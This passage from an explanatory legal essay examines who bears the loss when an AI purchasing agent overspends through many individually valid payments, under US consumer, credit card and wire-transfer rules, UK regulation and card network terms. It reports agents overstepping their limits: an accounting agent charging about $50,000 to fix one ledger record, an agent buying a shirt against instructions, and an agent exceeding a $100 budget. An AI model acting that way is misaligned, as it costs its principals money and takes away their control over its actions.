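The task can also imply a limit. Suppose the principal sets no budget but asks for data for a report that a client has agreed to buy for $80. A human assistant would probably realise that the principal doesn't want to spend $108 on files. But it is hard to say which file was one too many, and the spending might be reasonable if the principal hoped to sell the report to other clients. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a similar problem with a single purchase. An agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's instructions but leaves only an hour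 to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition.

Finally, suppose the principal asks for whatever files the report needs and never thinks about the total. If all twelve files were useful, the agent had implied authority to buy them, even if the bill is a surprise. There is no aggregate violation, because there was no limit to break. But the agent's authority still has some bounds, even if nobody mentioned a budget. The accounting agent described earlier ran up about $50,000 in charges while trying to correct one ledger record, and a human accountant would have known to stop and ask long before that.

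The seller's position is much the same in all four versions. The seller receives a valid payment from the principal's wallet for an ordinary file at the usual price. It can't see the agent's instructions or the day's total, and the principal may have paid for eleven similar files without complaint. The agent therefore probably had apparent authority to buy the twelfth, and the seller can keep the $9.

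A spending limit that the seller and the bank have never seen can still apply between the principal and the agent's provider, but it is much less likely to help the principal recover money from the seller or the bank.

### Consumer accounts under Regulation E

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. This seems to favour a principal whose agent ignored a limit, since apparent authority isn't part of the test.

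But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a means of access to the account, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, the consumer is "fully liable" for transfers by a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them.

BankersOnline's *Unauthorized Authorized Debits* discusses a case similar to the argument that if each payment was authorised, all of them together were. A customer lends someone a card and PIN for one specific transaction, and the borrower then makes others. According to the commentary it quotes, the customer is liable for the extra transactions too, because the customer handed over the card and PIN, even though the customer never authorised those transactions.

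Oddly, this can leave a careful consumer with less protection than a careless one. Under the version of the commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, negligence doesn't increase a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, so someone who writes the PIN on a card is still protected against a thief. But a consumer who gives the card to an agent with careful written limits loses that protection if the agent ignores those limits.

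The consumer can end this liability for future transfers by notifying the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers. The rule does not provide for a notice that the agent may spend only another $1.

Regulation E also refers to a "person", and Chargeflow points out that the regulation doesn't settle whether an AI agent is one. This may not matter much for overspending. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer arguably made the transfer. If the company behind the agent counts as the person, the consumer gave that company access to the account.

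Lawyers disagree about how much risk banks face. Lande (2026) warns that AI tools could "dramatically increase bank liability" under Regulation E, whereas Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled in the banks' favour. Lande's warning is easiest to accept for attacks, because Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained access through fraud. The regulation could therefore protect a consumer against thieves like those in the stolen-key incident, but it is harder to see how it would protect a consumer whose own agent lost track of its total spending.

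*Agentic AI Payments*, published in January 2026 by the Consumer Bankers Association, the banking industry's trade group, is more cautious than Goodwin. It concludes that consumers "may" be liable for their agents' mistakes and reports that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance. In November, Chargeflow still found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents.

### Credit cards under Regulation Z

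Regulation Z protects credit card holders, but its definition of unauthorised use is narrower. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. State law usually determines whether the user had authority.

The official comments again deal with someone who has permission to use a card and exceeds that permission. The cardholder is liable unless they have told the issuer that this person may no longer use the card. A private $100 limit therefore doesn't make the twelfth purchase unauthorised.

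Apparent authority can matter even when nobody gave the user permission. In a case before the federal appeals court in Washington, published by FindLaw, an employee ran up charges on her company's American Express card. Both sides agreed that she had neither actual nor implied authority to use it. The company could still be liable if she had apparent authority, so the court had to decide whether she did.

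If the use was unauthorised, the cardholder's liability for a whole series of purchases is at most $50, and it is usually zero for an online order placed with the card number alone. These protections also cover business cards, although a company with at least ten employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.

The research agent's principal would also have difficulty meeting the requirement of no benefit, because the twelfth file may have been worth $9 to the report. Even if the agent had no authority to buy the file, the principal would have to explain why receiving it wasn't a benefit.

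Credit card holders can also dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin explains that the merchant usually bears the loss in these cases, and expects some consumers who merely regret a purchase to claim a delivery problem. The seller of the twelfth file delivered what the agent ordered, so the principal shouldn't win on this ground.

### Business payments under Article 4A

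Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model laws that every US state has adopted, governs wire transfers and most business payment orders. It gives a customer a better way to enforce a spending limit against the bank.

A bank and its customer normally agree on a security procedure for checking that payment orders are genuine. Under section 4A-202, as published by Counsel Stack, an order that passes the procedure binds the customer "whether or not authorized". This applies only if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed the procedure and the customer's written restrictions on accepting orders.

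The official comments reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 55-4A-203* (2019) explain why ordinary agency law doesn't work well here. A bank employee who sees an electronic message can't tell who caused it or what authority that person had, so the bank relies on the security procedure.

Suppose a company's agent may pay suppliers up to $100,000 a day, but sends twelve orders of $9,000 in one day. If the limit is only in the agent's instructions, the bank can check each order correctly and the company is still liable for all $108,000. The exception for some fraudulent orders doesn't help the company when someone it entrusted with payments caused the order.

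If the company had given the bank the daily limit in writing, the bank couldn't show that it followed the restriction when it accepted the twelfth order. The ordinary law of agency would then apply. The bank could hardly argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority, so it would probably bear the $9,000 loss.

The comments mention limits on the amount of an order, lists of approved payees, and bans on orders that exceed the balance in a specified account. They don't mention a limit on the daily total, but the rule covers written restrictions generally. The bank doesn't have to follow a restriction if it didn't receive adequate notice or if the restriction conflicts with its written agreement with the customer, so a company should agree on the daily limit with the bank in advance.

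A customer may not be entitled to a refund even if a payment was unauthorised. The comments describe a 1986 case, *Gatoil v. Forest Hill State Bank*, in which someone without authority transferred money from a joint venture's account to pay one of its debts. The court refused to make the bank refund the money, because the joint venture had lost nothing. The same reasoning could apply if the company owed the twelfth supplier $9,000 anyway.

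It is unclear whether any of these rules would cover the research agent's purchases in USDC. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that federal consumer protections may not apply to some or all cryptocurrency payments, and that agents may choose these payment methods because they are cheaper.

### The United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 let a payer consent to either a single payment or a series of payments, so the consent itself can include a limit on the total. The variable recurring payments described earlier work this way. A limit that appears only in an agent's instructions isn't part of the consent, so it probably wouldn't help the customer in a dispute with the bank.

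Automatic purchases are harder to reconcile with the rules on authentication. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that strong customer authentication normally requires the payer to know the amount and the payee, but an agent may choose both long after the customer has approved the arrangement. The article suggests that customers could authenticate at the start and authorise the agent to act after that, but notes that no specific guidance exists on liability.

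UK regulators have since published a joint statement on AI agents. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), they want businesses to consider how consumers give agents permission, who is responsible for mistakes and how consumers can put them right. They emphasise that businesses remain responsible for their agents' actions under existing consumer law. That principle could help a consumer claim against the company that provides the agent, but it doesn't settle who pays when every purchase met the rules and together they exceeded the budget.

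### What card companies have promised

The major card networks promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, which is more generous than federal law. But the promise helps only if the transaction counts as unauthorised, so it doesn't solve the problem of an agent that exceeds its budget.

According to Goodwin, Visa's newer rules require companies that let users buy through AI agents to register with the network, verify the user's instructions, enforce controls that match the permission the user gave, and keep detailed records. A company that follows these rules should avoid network penalties, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

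Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, told Umoh that the network needs to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. He also wants people to be able to refuse a purchase if the agent goes wrong. These plans are meant to prevent mistakes and do not include a promise of refunds.

American Express went further on 14 April 2026, when it announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover purchases on US credit cards that depart from the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what the customer approved. The agent must send American Express this record, and the customer must first try to return the purchase. American Express may refuse a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

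Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider currently offering such protection, but American Express says it will be available "in the future". The published terms also don't specify how the protection would apply to a budget for several purchases. If a customer approved data files at up to $10 each, the twelfth $9 file matches that approval. The customer has a much better claim if they also approved a $100 total, because the twelfth file exceeds it.

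### What a signed record can prove

A signed record can show that someone with the user's credentials approved a particular text, and that nobody has changed it since. This is useful if the user claims to have set a $100 limit and the agent's provider denies it. The record doesn't show that the user read the text carefully, or that the text expressed everything they wanted.

Aashis Luitel's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026) gives an example of how separate records can leave a dispute unresolved. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of an order through the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All these records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task the user gave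 the agent.

Luitel proposes connecting the records. Before the agent starts, its provider would turn the request into specific limits for the user to approve. The provider would then sign a record linking the user, the agent and the task, and the software would check each action against the limits before taking it.

The research agent's principal also needs to know that no payments are missing from the record. Twelve receipts prove that the agent spent $108, but any eleven show only $99, which is within the budget. Signatures can show that nobody altered the receipts, but not that nobody left one out. The principal can prove overspending with a record of the limit and enough payments to exceed it, but the agent's provider needs a complete list to prove that the agent stayed within the limit.

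A signed record can also hurt the principal. Suppose the principal asks the agent to spend no more than $100 a day, but the provider's form includes only the $10 cap. If the principal signs without noticing, the provider can use the form as evidence that there was no daily limit. Budget fields in payment protocols could prevent this, but only if people fill them in correctly.

Access to the evidence is another problem. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* advises companies to check whether their contracts entitle them to the agent's logs and records of its instructions. Otherwise, a principal who typed the limit into a chat may have to ask the provider for evidence to support a claim against that same provider.

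In July 2026, US senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill that would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the government's standards agency to find or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. But Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require different companies to link their records.

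### Who bears the loss when nothing is settled

In practice, whoever has already paid bears the loss unless they can recover it from someone else. For the twelve files, that is the principal. If a card issuer reverses the payment, the seller usually bears the loss. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that the outcome will often depend on which party can prove its version of events.

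In *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, Greenwood gives reasons for holding the consumer, the agent's provider or the merchant responsible, but finds no definitive ruling. In September 2026, six large banks complained of an "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

Goodwin expects the hardest disputes to be between users and the platforms that provide their agents. Courts will have to decide them under general legal principles, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

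The principal has a strong case if it gave the platform a $100 limit. The platform had both the limit and the payments, so it could have checked the total against the limit, while the seller and the bank could not. A platform that invites people to give instructions in ordinary language should expect them to rely on those instructions. If the principal has to keep its own count and stop the agent in time, the agent saves it much less work.

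The platform can reply that the principal received twelve useful files at the normal price. It can enforce only the limits it knows about and count only the payments it can see. If the agent pays partly with a card from another company, the platform may not have the true total. If users could decide after seeing the bill that they had never authorised so much spending, platforms would have to ask for approval before every purchase.

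These replies are convincing when the principal never set a limit, but not when the platform accepted a limit and failed to enforce it on payments it handled. The files' value might reduce the compensation, but it doesn't change what the principal told the agent. If the task only implied a limit, the platform should be responsible when any sensible assistant would have stopped. That is easy to argue for a $50,000 attempt to fix one ledger record, but much harder for $108 spent on data for an $80 report.

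A principal that runs the agent on its own software may have no platform to claim against. Even when there is a platform, few people would pursue a claim over a $9 file, so the principal will usually bear small losses regardless of who has the better argument.
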